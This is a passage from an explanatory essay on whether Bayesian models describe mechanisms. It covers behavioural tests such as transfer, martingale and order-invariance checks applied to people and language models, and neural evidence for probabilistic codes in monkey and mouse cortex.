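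A delta rule with a fixed learning rate meets the weaker condition, the martingale property, but it isn't Bayesian, because it gives recent tosses more weight and so their order matters. When it generates its own tosses, a run of heads raises the forecast and makes further heads more likely, until it produces almost nothing but heads or almost nothing but tails. Predictive Monte Carlo would therefore recover a prior containing only two-headed and two-tailed coins. That prior rules out a coin with a bias of 0.7, but the rule responds sensibly to a real coin with that bias.

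Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their transformers. They argue that when the samples match a known prior or posterior, the match shows that the method worked. This argument does not cover cases without a match, such as when they gave the regression network examples of a task unlike the eight it had learned. The samples then matched neither of the two candidate posteriors, and they could not tell whether the network had some other posterior or the method had failed.

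The prospects are less clear for language models. In earlier tests, which Aswadi and colleagues cite, large language models' forecasts violated the martingale property. Ordinary text also has no obvious equivalent of the fraction of heads, because nobody knows which hidden quantity a continuation would reveal.

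## When does a behavioural fit say something about the mechanism?

A modeller can recover a prior from a system's behaviour even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it. The recovered prior might still be evidence about the mechanism, but philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how strong that evidence is.

### Realism and instrumentalism

*Bayesian realism* is the view that a successful Bayesian model reflects the structure of the mechanism. *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2014) contrasts it with *instrumentalism*, which treats the model as a tool for predicting behaviour that may or may not reflect the mechanism. If people's judgements from sight and touch match the cue-combination formula, a realist infers that their brains represent probabilities and combine them by something close to Bayes' rule, while an instrumentalist infers only that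 the formula will predict their next judgements.

Realists argue that the model's success would otherwise be a miracle. The neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and colleagues reasoned in a similar way in 2006, when they wrote that near-optimal behaviour implies that neurons represent probability distributions. This argument depends on how likely a non-Bayesian mechanism was to fail. A good fit multiplies the odds in favour of a Bayesian mechanism by

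$$\frac{P(\text{good fit} \mid \text{Bayesian mechanism})}{P(\text{good fit} \mid \text{some other mechanism})}$$

Suppose a Bayesian mechanism would pass a test with a probability of 0.9 and other mechanisms would pass it with a probability of 0.6. A pass then raises the odds that the mechanism is Bayesian by a factor of only 1.5. If the test were harder and other mechanisms would pass with a probability of only 0.1, the same fit would raise the odds by a factor of 9.

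Non-Bayesian mechanisms can also combine cues well. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, point out that an observer who adds the cues linearly with the right weights, however those were found, will perform exactly like the Bayesian observer. A suitable lookup table would also work. Orhan and Ma later provided an example with networks that came close to optimal performance in nine tasks after learning only from correct answers. Such systems find good weights because feedback and natural selection favour accurate responses, whatever mechanism produces them.

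In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès defend instrumentalism by looking at how researchers use Bayesian models. Experiments such as Ernst and Banks's compare performance with a benchmark but provide no data on how the brain acquires or transforms the cues. Modellers also tend to choose the prior and the loss function for convenience. Many assume squared error because it is easy to minimise, without evidence that people penalise errors that way.

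These criticisms of the experiments are fair, but they don't show that the brain lacks a Bayesian mechanism, and Colombo and Seriès don't claim they do. They would take a realist view if researchers fixed the prior and loss in advance, using independent studies, and the models then accurately predicted behaviour in new situations and the activity of neurons. A realist could accept the same standard, so much of the disagreement is about how far the existing evidence meets it.

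Some critics go further and argue that brains could not be Bayesian mechanisms because inference is too demanding. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) points out that the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy, must respond within milliseconds, and would need vast resources to represent distributions over thousands of variables. This is a good argument against exact inference about everything at once, but a weak one against a mechanism for a narrow task, because two counters are enough for the coin and a weighted sum is enough for two cues.

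### Transfer to untrained conditions

Maloney and Mamassian proposed a harder test, which they called *Bayesian transfer*. Suppose that a system always gives two cues the weights 0.8 and 0.2, which are optimal for standard deviations of 1 and 2. Now let both standard deviations be 2. The variances of the fixed-weight and Bayesian estimates are

$$0.8^2 \times 4 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 2.72, \qquad 0.5^2 \times 4 + 0.5^2 \times 4 = 2.0$$

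The fixed-weight system could learn the new weights from feedback, but a Bayesian observer who can tell how noisy the cues are would use the new weights immediately. The test is therefore most informative on the first trials after the change, or when the experimenter gives no feedback.

A lookup table with a separate entry for every condition could pass an ordinary test with several noise levels. But an experiment with three priors, three noise levels and three loss functions has 27 combinations. A Bayesian observer who has learned the nine components can handle all 27, while the table needs training on each combination.

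Experiments on people have had mixed results. In Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, 26 people looked for a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots scattered around its true position gave a noisy cue, and feedback taught people where black octopuses and white octopuses tended to hide. After three blocks of trials, the dots in some trials were twice as scattered as any before. Under the wider of the two priors, a Bayesian with perfect knowledge would lower the weight on the centre of the dots from 0.85 to 0.58, but people did not reliably lower it.

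In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told people that one kind of octopus was more spread out than the other. They gave the new, more scattered dots less weight, but still far more than the optimum. In a third experiment, people saw all the levels of scatter from the start and their weights were still suboptimal, so transfer was not the only problem. People may never have learned the priors accurately. Kiryakova and colleagues also describe an earlier, simpler experiment in which people learned one prior at a time and then immediately changed their weights when given a pairing they had not practised.

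To separate poor transfer from a mistaken prior, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, compared each person with a Bayesian who had that person's own estimates of the prior and the noise:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{\text{observed change in the weight on the cue}}{\text{change predicted from the person's own estimates}}$$

For example, suppose someone gives a familiar cue a weight of 0.80 and should give a new one 0.50. If they give it 0.65, their score is 0.5. A Bayesian observer would score 1, and someone who did not adapt would score 0.

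People guessed where a coin had landed in a pond from the splashes around it, and in the transfer trials they got no feedback on where it had landed. The average score was 0.59 for those who had learned two priors one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learned them together, but this difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people did better when the new level of scatter lay between two familiar levels than when it lay outside them, but they fell short of the Bayesian prediction in both cases. Lin and colleagues replicated the main results with new participants.

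These scores are too high for a simple lookup table, but they don't require Bayesian inference. A learner that fits a smooth curve through the conditions it knows would also adapt partially, and would have more trouble outside their range. Even a perfect score would not rule out such a learner. Orhan and Ma's network adapted well to unfamiliar reliabilities without being given a separate prior and likelihood. A low score would not rule out Bayesian inference either, because people may use a different prior or loss function in each task, as Colombo and Seriès note.

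### Coherent forecasts

Forecasts can also be tested against one another, which does not require knowing the system's prior. One condition is the martingale property from the previous section. If the forecast of heads is $p$, and it becomes $p_H$ after heads and $p_T$ after tails, the property requires that

$$p\,p_H + (1-p)\,p_T = p$$

The other condition is *order-invariance*, which requires the forecast to be the same after the same tosses in any order.

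An error-correcting rule with a fixed rate meets the first condition but not the second. With a rate of 0.2, a forecast of 0.5 moves to 0.6 after heads or 0.4 after tails, which average 0.5. But the forecast ends at 0.48 after heads then tails, and at 0.52 after tails then heads. A Bayesian who believes the coin's bias is fixed must give the same forecast for both orders.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale property to language models. Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished treatment. A company gives a language model the 50 results and has it generate the other 50. Under the martingale property, generating several results first should not change the model's average forecast for the next patient, because the generated results contain no new information.

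Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held when the models generated short continuations, but their forecasts drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not fall with more data as a Bayesian model's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too broad, because some Bayesian forecasters also violate the condition the experiments tested. In the fifth section's example, a person secretly switches between two coins. After one head, the Bayesian forecast is 0.64 for the next toss but 0.62 for the one after, because there is more time for a switch. The order of the data matters in that task too. The experiments therefore count against a Bayesian who believes that order is irrelevant. This belief was correct for the data in the experiments,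 but order usually matters in the text that language models learn from.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate order-invariance and ask how much this costs. They measure the cost by the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast, and split its average over all orders of the same data into two parts:

$$\text{average cost of one order} = \text{cost of the averaged forecast} + \text{cost of using only one order}$$

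After one head and one tail, the rule with a rate of 0.2 forecasts 0.48 or 0.52, depending on which came first. The Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior is 0.5 in both cases. Using either of the rule's forecasts instead adds about 0.0012 bits of loss. The two forecasts average exactly 0.5, so all of the added loss comes from using only one order. A system can therefore fail the order-invariance test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian.

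Chlon and colleagues measured these losses in two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. After 256 coin-like observations, the loss was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. In a regression task with one input variable, the smaller model's loss on the next digit fell from 0.39 bits after 25 examples to 0.13 bits after 100.

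The coin results are less impressive than they look. A forecast of 0.62 when the Bayesian forecast is 0.70 also adds 0.020 bits of loss, and that is a large error after 256 tosses. Reporting the observed frequency after 179 heads in 256 tosses would add less than 0.00001 bits. The results show that order effects increase the loss only modestly, but "Bayesian in expectation" is a generous description of forecasts that are less accurate than a frequency count.

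### Do human beliefs move too much?

Researchers can also test the martingale property on people, by following their beliefs as news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed the comparison of movement and lost uncertainty that the previous section introduced. If a belief changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the difference between the two is

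$$(\pi'-\pi)^2 - \big[\pi(1-\pi) - \pi'(1-\pi')\big] = (2\pi-1)(\pi-\pi')$$

Under the martingale property, $\pi'$ equals $\pi$ on average, so the right-hand side averages to zero. A person whose beliefs swing back and forth without becoming more certain therefore violates the property.

For example, the probability that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 1/4. If the first coin is tails, the probability falls to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of $1/4 \times 3/4$.

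Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their loss of uncertainty justified. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable trait. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of updating, neglecting base rates and overreacting to news both cause excess movement.

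In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a much larger violation in a survey of expected wages, where average movement was 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty. Careless answers can inflate this figure. Someone who believes a probability is 0.5 but randomly reports 0.4 or 0.6 adds an average of 0.02 to the movement with each new report, while the measured uncertainty stays the same. Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that such errors are unlikely to explain the whole result.

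*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This could reconcile excess movement with the conservatism in the urn experiments, where people changed their beliefs too little. Laboratory studies have mostly used strong evidence, whereas news often arrives as a stream of weak signals.

A system can also pass the test without a Bayesian mechanism. Prices in a large sports betting market showed nearly equal movement and uncertainty reduction after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Traders can profit by correcting predictable errors in a price, so prices may behave like a posterior even if no trader has calculated one. A baseball forecasting program in the same study did slightly worse, because its uncertainty reduction was a little larger than its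 movement.

### Predicting a network's errors

Many mechanisms will get the same answers right because feedback rewards accuracy, but feedback does not reward any particular error. If a Bayesian model predicts the size of a system's errors under conditions the system never trained on, the match is therefore harder to explain by training alone. Feder and Urbanke (2026) made predictions of this kind for small transformers in *Learning Source Structure*.

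Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on many sequences from one family, in which each of 64 symbols stood for a square on an eight-by-eight grid. The row and the column changed independently, each according to its own table of probabilities, and the probabilities were new in each sequence. A Bayesian model with this structure built in has to learn two tables of 64 entries each, whereas one that treats every symbol separately has to learn a table of 4,096. They then scrambled which symbol stood for which square, without changing the transformer's weights. The transformer and the Bayesian model with the grid structure both continued to treat each symbol as its old square, although the resulting rows and columns no longer changed independently.

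A Bayesian who is certain that they are independent can never learn the connection. Write $R$ and $C$ for the present row and column, $R'$ and $C'$ for the next ones, and $H$ for entropy. The extra loss, compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, approaches

$$H(R' \mid R) + H(C' \mid C) - H(R', C' \mid R, C)$$

A simpler case is two fair coins that always land the same way. Forecasting them separately gives a loss of two bits per pair, when one bit would be enough, so the false assumption adds one bit per pair however long the sequence is. For the grid with fairly uneven probabilities, the predicted limit of the extra loss was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian model's was 2.299 bits on the same sequences, so neither had quite reached the limit.

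Another test replaced the probability tables after 256 symbols, without signalling the change to either forecaster. Because the Bayesian model treats rows and columns separately, replacing both tables should add twice as much loss as replacing one.

The remaining tests used sequences in which some symbols were more common overall than others, with new frequencies for each sequence. When a symbol first appears, there are no examples yet of what follows it, but the Bayesian model can still use what followed other symbols, because common symbols are likely to follow any symbol. In a control family of sequences without these shared frequencies, the model gives every symbol equal probability after a new one. The transformers' predictions were close to the Bayesian model's in both families.

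Feder and Urbanke also measured how much it helps to remember which symbol followed which. If the probabilities for the next symbol are the same after every symbol, the order of the earlier symbols is useless, and looking for patterns in it makes forecasts slightly worse. If the probabilities differ enough, order helps once the sequence is long enough. To measure this in transformers, they compared one trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled versions.

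| Test | Quantity, in bits per symbol | Bayesian model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled symbols | Extra loss that remains | 2.237 | 2.309 |
| New tables for rows and columns | Added loss after 1,024 symbols | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| First appearance of a symbol | Loss above the Bayesian model's, after 64 symbols | 0 | 0.012 |
| Value of order | Gain after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

In the third row, a forecaster that used only symbol frequencies did 0.211 bits worse than the Bayesian model. The gap between the transformer and the Bayesian model was 0.012 bits, about as large as its standard error.

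The tests are not equally informative. The last two rows come from the kinds of sequences the transformers trained on, where reaching the lowest training loss already requires Bayesian forecasts, so they show that training worked well. The changed tables were new to the transformer, but Feder and Urbanke point out that any forecaster that treats rows and columns separately and in the same way would show the doubling. The scrambled symbols provide the best evidence, because a more flexible learner would eventually have learned the connection between rows and columns and reduced its loss.

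Two forecasters can have the same average loss but make different forecasts. If the true probability of heads is 0.5, for example, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 have equal average loss. On sequences from the training family, equal losses do imply equal forecasts, because the difference in average loss is the KL divergence between the transformer's forecasts and the Bayesian ones. This need not hold for test sequences from elsewhere, such as the scrambled ones. Comparing the forecasts themselves would be a stricter test. The networks were also small, with at most 26 million weights, and Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

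### Strong rivals

How much we can infer about the mechanism from a fit also depends on which other models fit worse. Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with a forecaster that uses the observed frequencies, and found Qwen2.5's forecasts closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when data were scarce. But the frequency forecaster gives zero probability to any symbol it has not yet seen. With four symbols, this happened in every test with one example and in 75% of tests with 16 examples. Almost any cautious forecaster would look better. They also compared Qwen2.5 with a frequency forecaster that adds one to every count. They class this forecaster as non-Bayesian, although for a coin it gives exactly the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior.

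A fairer alternative would perform well on the training conditions and have about as much freedom to fit the data as the Bayesian model. For coin forecasts, a leaky count or an error-correcting rule with a fitted learning rate would be reasonable. The simple boundary rules that outperformed the Bayesian models of confidence in the third section were alternatives of this kind. Adler and Ma therefore recommend fitting Bayesian and non-Bayesian models to behaviour before looking for either in neural activity. They also warn that nobody can test every possible Bayesian model, so rejecting one does not rule out the others.

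Optimal behaviour is better evidence of a Bayesian mechanism when simpler algorithms can't produce it. Egger and Jazayeri (2018), in *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference*, asked people to reproduce a time interval after measuring it once or twice. Measurements of longer intervals are noisier, so simple algorithms can't combine two measurements optimally. People did use the second measurement to improve their estimates, but they fell short of the Bayesian optimum, and a nonlinear updating rule described their behaviour. Optimal performance here would have been much better evidence for Bayesian inference than optimal performance in an ordinary cue-combination task.

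According to Colombo and Seriès, a prediction can be new because nobody knew the result, because the modeller did not build the model to fit it, or because no existing rival predicts it. Many Bayesian predictions are new only in the first two ways. A prediction favours a Bayesian mechanism over another only if the other mechanism would produce a different result.

### What behaviour cannot distinguish

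Suppose a system transfers to new conditions, gives coherent forecasts and makes errors of the predicted size, and the Bayesian model fits its behaviour better than every serious rival. Its internal states must then record whatever its later forecasts depend on, such as whether a forecast of 2/3 came after one toss or ten.

Passing does not show what form that record takes. The two-counter device from the first section would pass, but so would one that stored every toss and recounted them for each forecast, much as a transformer can look back over its whole input. Only the two-counter device carries a compact summary from one toss to the next and updates it. A printed table of forecasts would be impractical if it had to cover many new conditions, but no finite set of tests rules it out completely.

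Behaviour also doesn't show whether the prior is a separate part of the system. A network might have one set of weights for the prior and another for the likelihood, or training might have merged the two, as it did in the single unit in the second section. To find out, researchers would have to change the part that seems to hold the prior and see whether the responses shift as Bayes' rule predicts while the likelihood stays the same.

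## Does the brain represent and use probabilities?

Researchers can record from neurons to look for a prior or a posterior directly, instead of inferring it from a subject's responses. But other activity is easy to mistake for one, because neurons respond to many things that go along with uncertainty. For example, a low-contrast image evokes fewer spikes in the visual cortex and is also harder to judge, so a neuron that signalled only contrast would seem to signal uncertainty too.

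### What neural evidence has to show

To rule out such explanations, researchers can check whether neural activity tracks uncertainty while the stimulus stays the same. The number of spikes an image evokes varies each time it appears, so the animal's evidence varies too, and a signal for uncertainty should vary with it.

The activity should also predict the animal's choice on the same trial, because a decoder can extract information that the animal never uses. Orhan and Ma showed with artificial networks that even random combinations of the inputs tend to preserve the width of a posterior.

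Finally, changing the activity should change the choice by the amount that the Bayesian model predicts. Without such an intervention, a third factor could explain the match between activity and choice. For example, if an animal's attention lapses, its neurons may respond less and its choices may get worse, even if those neurons play no part in the decision.

### Multiplying likelihoods by adding spikes

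Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the brain uses *probabilistic population codes*, in which neural activity is linearly related to the logarithms of probabilities. Let $f_i(s)$ be the average number of spikes that neuron $i$ fires for stimulus $s$, and let $r_i$ be the number it fires on one trial. If the neurons vary independently and their counts follow a Poisson distribution, the log likelihood is

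$$\log P(r \mid s) = \sum_i r_i \log f_i(s) - \sum_i f_i(s) + \text{constant}$$

If the neurons' preferred stimuli cover the range evenly, the sum of the $f_i(s)$ is about the same for every stimulus and drops out. Now suppose that another population with the same average responses fires $r_i'$ spikes. Adding the two log likelihoods gives

$$\log P(r \mid s) + \log P(r' \mid s) = \sum_i (r_i + r_i') \log f_i(s) + \text{constant}$$

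The right-hand side is what a decoder would get from a single population that fired $r_i + r_i'$ spikes. Adding the logarithms of two likelihoods multiplies the likelihoods, so a circuit can multiply them by adding spikes.

For example, suppose one neuron fires four spikes on average for a vertical bar and one for a horizontal bar, while another neuron does the reverse. Each extra spike from the first neuron multiplies the odds of a vertical bar by four. If the two neurons fire three and two spikes, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1. If a similar pair fires four and two, it is 16 to 1. Adding the counts gives seven and four, for a ratio of $4^3$, or 64 to 1, which is the product of the two ratios. A prior in the same format could be added too. Prior odds of 4 to 1 for vertical would have the same effect as one extra spike from the first neuron.

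The total number of spikes also encodes the uncertainty. If the tuning curves (the functions $f_i$) are Gaussian with a width of 10°, 25 spikes give a likelihood with a standard deviation of 2°, and 100 spikes give a standard deviation of 1°.

*Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* used the same formula to estimate an animal's direction of movement from simulated neurons. Replacing the Poisson assumption with Gaussian noise hardly changed the results. But the formula ignores the noise that real neurons share, so it can count the same evidence twice. Ignoring this noise probably affects how precise the decoder is.

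### Sampling over time

*Neural sampling* is a different proposal, in which each pattern of activity in a neural population stands for one possible state of the world. Over time, each pattern occurs in proportion to the posterior probability of the state it stands for.

Suppose an image probably contains an edge at A or at B, and one neuron represents each possible edge. The posterior gives A alone a probability of 0.60, B alone 0.30, both 0.05 and neither 0.05. A circuit that samples from this posterior should spend 60% of its time with only the A neuron active, 30% with only the B neuron active, 5% with both active and 5% with neither active.

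It can do this without storing the four probabilities as a list. The two neurons take turns to update at random. When B is active, A switches on with probability 0.05/0.35, about 0.14. When B is silent, A switches on with probability 0.60/0.65, about 0.92. Similarly, B switches on with probability 0.08 when A is active and 0.86 when A is silent. In the long run, the pair visits the four states in the right proportions, which preserves the link between the edges. If the neurons had the same average activity but fired independently, both would be active 23% of the time instead of 5%.

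However, sampling takes time. Even with 20 independent samples, an estimate of a probability of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.09, and successive brain states are unlikely to be independent.

### Telling the codes apart

| | Probabilistic population code | Neural sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity is linear in | log probabilities | probabilities |
| Greater uncertainty appears as | fewer spikes | more variable activity |
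| Reading a probability requires | a weighted sum of spikes | enough time for many samples |
| Activity without a stimulus | no specific prediction | samples from the prior |

Variability has therefore become the main evidence for sampling. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory in which variability in neural responses directly encodes perceptual uncertainty. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) compares this idea with recordings from macaque primary visual cortex and reports that sampling explains features of the neurons' variability if the prior matches the statistics of natural images.

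Mechanisms other than sampling from a posterior can also make neural activity more variable when a stimulus is uncertain. One example is a circuit that divides each neuron's input by a noisy sum of its neighbours' activity. The codes can also be compatible. Neurons might sample small features of an image while the log probabilities of its overall orientation are linear in their spike counts. Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2023), in *A General Method for Testing Bayesian Models using Neural Data*, conclude that there is still no decisive evidence for one code over the others.

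### Uncertainty in the visual cortex of monkeys

Researchers can look for uncertainty in neural activity without knowing how the brain encodes it. Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020), in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of two monkeys as they judged whether a pattern's orientation came from a narrow or a wide category. Uncertainty matters in this task because the best boundary between the categories depends on the sensory noise. Adler and Ma used the same kind of task with people.

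Walker, Cotton and colleagues trained an artificial network to convert the monkeys' neural activity on each trial into a likelihood for every possible orientation. The whole likelihood function predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate of the orientation did. This was still true after they took the true orientation into account, which suggests that random changes in neural activity changed the monkeys' uncertainty and, through it, their decisions.

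This is some of the most direct evidence that the brain uses uncertainty, but it is correlational. A lapse of attention could widen the decoded likelihood and separately affect the choice. The result also doesn't show that the monkeys used uncertainty as Bayes' rule requires. If a monkey shifted its decision boundary linearly with uncertainty, as many of Adler and Ma's participants seemed to, the width of the likelihood would still help predict its choices.

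### A prior in the timing of movements

In *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019) studied how a prior affects activity in the frontal cortex. Two monkeys saw two flashes, then had to wait for the same length of time as the time between them before moving their eyes or a joystick. In some blocks the intervals ranged from 480 to 800 milliseconds, and in others from 800 to 1,200. A cue showed which range applied, and the range could change after only a few trials.

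An interval of 800 milliseconds occurred in both ranges. Suppose a monkey measures this interval as exactly 800 milliseconds, and its measurement noise has a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds. Under the short prior, the true interval cannot be longer than 800 milliseconds, so the posterior mean is 736 milliseconds. Under the long prior, it cannot be shorter, so the posterior mean is 864 milliseconds. The monkeys' responses were biased in these opposite directions, and the bias appeared immediately after a switch.

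More than 60% of the neurons responded differently under the two priors. To study them together, Sohn and colleagues treated the population's activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the monkey waited for the second flash, this point moved along a path that curved during the range of intervals the prior allowed.

A curve like this can produce a Bayesian bias. Suppose the path is a semicircle, with the intervals 480, 560, 640, 720 and 800 spaced evenly along it. Projected onto the straight line between its two ends, they fall at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. Intervals near the ends of the range are squeezed together, as they are in the Bayesian estimates.

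When Sohn and colleagues read the neural activity along such a line, the readings matched the Bayesian model they had fitted to behaviour, with an $R^2$ of 0.993 for the short prior and 0.996 for the long one. A straight line would fit the five points from the semicircle with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so these high values are limited evidence for the model. A more informative result is that the Bayesian curve fitted the readings better than a straight line with the same number of free parameters. It did not fit better for activity between 480 and 800 milliseconds under the long prior, when the second flash could not yet occur.

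The reading also predicted how fast activity moved after the second flash. Activity was slower when the reading was higher, with correlations of −0.74 under the short prior and −0.51 under the long one, and slower activity led to later responses. Sohn and colleagues tested three other possible sources of the bias: changes in speed before the second flash, the brief response to that flash, and the threshold for moving. The recordings did not show the pattern that any of these would produce.

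The researchers altered the activity only in artificial networks trained on the same task, not in the monkeys. Pushing the networks' states towards the middle of the curve increased the bias. The curve represents an estimate of the interval rather than a posterior. The prior and the timing noise may both have shaped it during training, so the brain might store one curve for each prior and choose between them, much like using a lookup table. Researchers could test this by changing the timing noise without retraining and checking whether the curve adjusts.

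### Prior information across the mouse brain

In the timing task, a cue indicated which prior the monkeys should use. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, trained mice on a task that required them to infer the prior. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*.

A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and 139 mice turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The probability that the pattern appeared on the right was 0.2 in some blocks of trials and 0.8 in others. Each block lasted 20 to 100 trials, and nothing signalled a change of block. On some trials the pattern had zero contrast, so a mouse could rely only on what it had learned from earlier trials.

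Findling and colleagues calculated a *Bayes-optimal prior*, the best possible forecast for an observer who knows how the blocks work and has seen where every earlier pattern appeared. On zero-contrast trials, the mice were right 58.7% of the time. A simulated observer that drew its choices at random from the Bayes-optimal prior was right 61.1% of the time. This is a lenient benchmark, because always choosing the more probable side would be more accurate. The mice also recovered more slowly after a change of block, with a time constant of 5.0 trials compared with 2.4 for the simulated observer.

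The block affected choices most at zero contrast and barely affected them at full contrast. Mice that multiply a prior by a likelihood should show this pattern, whereas a habit of turning the wheel one way would affect choices equally at every contrast.

Findling and colleagues tried to reconstruct the Bayes-optimal prior from brain activity with a linear formula. They used activity from the half-second that ended 100 milliseconds before the pattern appeared. Slow changes in a recording can resemble slow changes in the prior, so they repeated the analysis with 1,000 artificial sequences of trials that the mouse had never seen. They counted a result as real only if the reconstruction was better than 95% of those for the artificial sequences.

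By this test, 73 of 242 brain regions, or 30%, carried information about the prior. Chance would produce about 12. When the researchers added imaging data from the surface of the cortex and applied a stricter correction for chance findings, 24% of regions still passed. These regions included early visual areas and areas involved in decisions and movement. On zero-contrast trials, the decoded prior also predicted which side the mice chose.

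The true number may be higher, because many regions had few recordings and a linear formula can miss some codes. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* found no trace of event probabilities anywhere in the cortex with a linear model, but found them in prefrontal and parietal areas with a more flexible one.

Findling and colleagues could also reconstruct the log odds of the prior, as probabilistic population codes require. This result does little to distinguish between the codes, because the Bayes-optimal prior always lies between 0.2 and 0.8 in this task. Over that range, a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in log odds, so a region that encodes probabilities would also seem to encode log odds.

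### Optimal priors and running averages

A running average of the mice's own past choices explained their behaviour better than the Bayes-optimal prior did, so the mice did not seem to calculate that prior. The running average follows the delta rule from the second section, with the mouse's choices in place of the coin tosses. The fitted averages had a median time constant of 5.45 trials, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.18.

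The two accounts differ most clearly after a mistake. Suppose the pattern usually appears on the right, and the mouse's prior for the right is 0.70. If the mouse correctly chooses right, the running average rises to 0.75. If it wrongly chooses left, the average falls to 0.57, even though the lack of a reward reveals that the pattern was on the right. An optimal observer would draw the same conclusion in both cases. The mice did worse on zero-contrast trials after such mistakes, as the running average predicts. An average of past stimuli would not produce this effect, and it explained the mice's choices less well.

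With the best time constant, which was close to the one the mice used, the simulated running average scored only 1.9% below the Bayes-optimal prior. The mice could therefore look nearly optimal while using a rule that ignores part of the evidence.

Findling and colleagues could also reconstruct the running average from neural activity more accurately than the Bayes-optimal prior, using either electrode recordings or imaging. Choices simulated from the decoded Bayes-optimal prior were also less accurate after mistakes than after correct choices, even though the Bayes-optimal prior itself does not produce this difference. The decoded signal depended on at least the last five choices, not just the most recent one.

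One weakness of the comparison of accuracy is that Findling and colleagues used scores that were not corrected for slow drift. Correcting the running average would have required artificial sequences of choices with the same statistics as a mouse's own, and no model of the mice was good enough to generate them. Without the correction, they could not say which regions carried a significant signal for the running average. The asymmetry after mistakes is more convincing, because drift does not obviously explain it.

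In all the models that Findling and colleagues compared, the mouse multiplies its prior by a likelihood for the current image. The models differ in how the mouse learns the prior. The brain could therefore use Bayes' rule for the image even if it learns the prior across trials with a simpler rule, such as the running average.

### Testing a model without choosing a code

To compare a Bayesian model with neural activity, researchers usually have to assume a neural code, so a failed prediction could mean that either the model or the assumed code is wrong. Lengyel and colleagues propose a method that works for any code in which a mixture of posteriors produces the same mixture of neural responses. These codes include neural sampling and *distributed distributional codes*, in which activity is linear in probabilities.

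The researcher first calculates the model's posterior for a set of baseline stimuli and for a test stimulus, then looks for weights $w_i$ that sum to one and satisfy

$$p(x \mid \text{test}) \approx \sum_i w_i\, p(x \mid \text{baseline}_i)$$

where $x$ is whatever the model infers from the stimulus. The same weights then predict the response to the test stimulus from the measured responses to the baseline stimuli:

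$$\text{response to test} \approx \sum_i w_i\, (\text{response to baseline}_i)$$

For example, suppose the probability that a bar is vertical is 0.50 for one baseline image and 0.98 for another, and a neuron fires 10 spikes for the first and 30 for the second. If the model gives the test image a probability of 0.74, which is an equal mixture of the baseline probabilities, the neuron should fire 20 spikes. A rival model that gives the test image 0.62 would need weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and would predict 15 spikes. The researcher can therefore use the neuron's response to decide between the models without knowing why it fires as it does for the baseline images.

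Lengyel and colleagues tried the method on simulated neurons from the visual cortex. The baseline stimuli were 20 striped patterns, and the test stimuli were 210 combinations of two patterns. The model that had generated the activity predicted the responses better than two simpler models did. They have not yet applied the method to real recordings.

The method fails for probabilistic population codes because they are linear in log probabilities. In the example, a neuron whose firing is linear in log odds would respond to a probability of 0.74 with 15.4 spikes. A researcher using the method would prefer the wrong model, which predicts 15 spikes.

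It can also fail if no mixture of the baseline posteriors comes close to the test posterior, or if something outside the model, such as the colour of the stimulus, changes between the baseline and the test. Models with many variables need very many baseline stimuli. Success would not show that neurons represent a whole posterior. The mean of a mixture of posteriors is the same mixture of their means, so neurons that encoded only the posterior mean would also pass.

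### Do neurons encode anything in particular?

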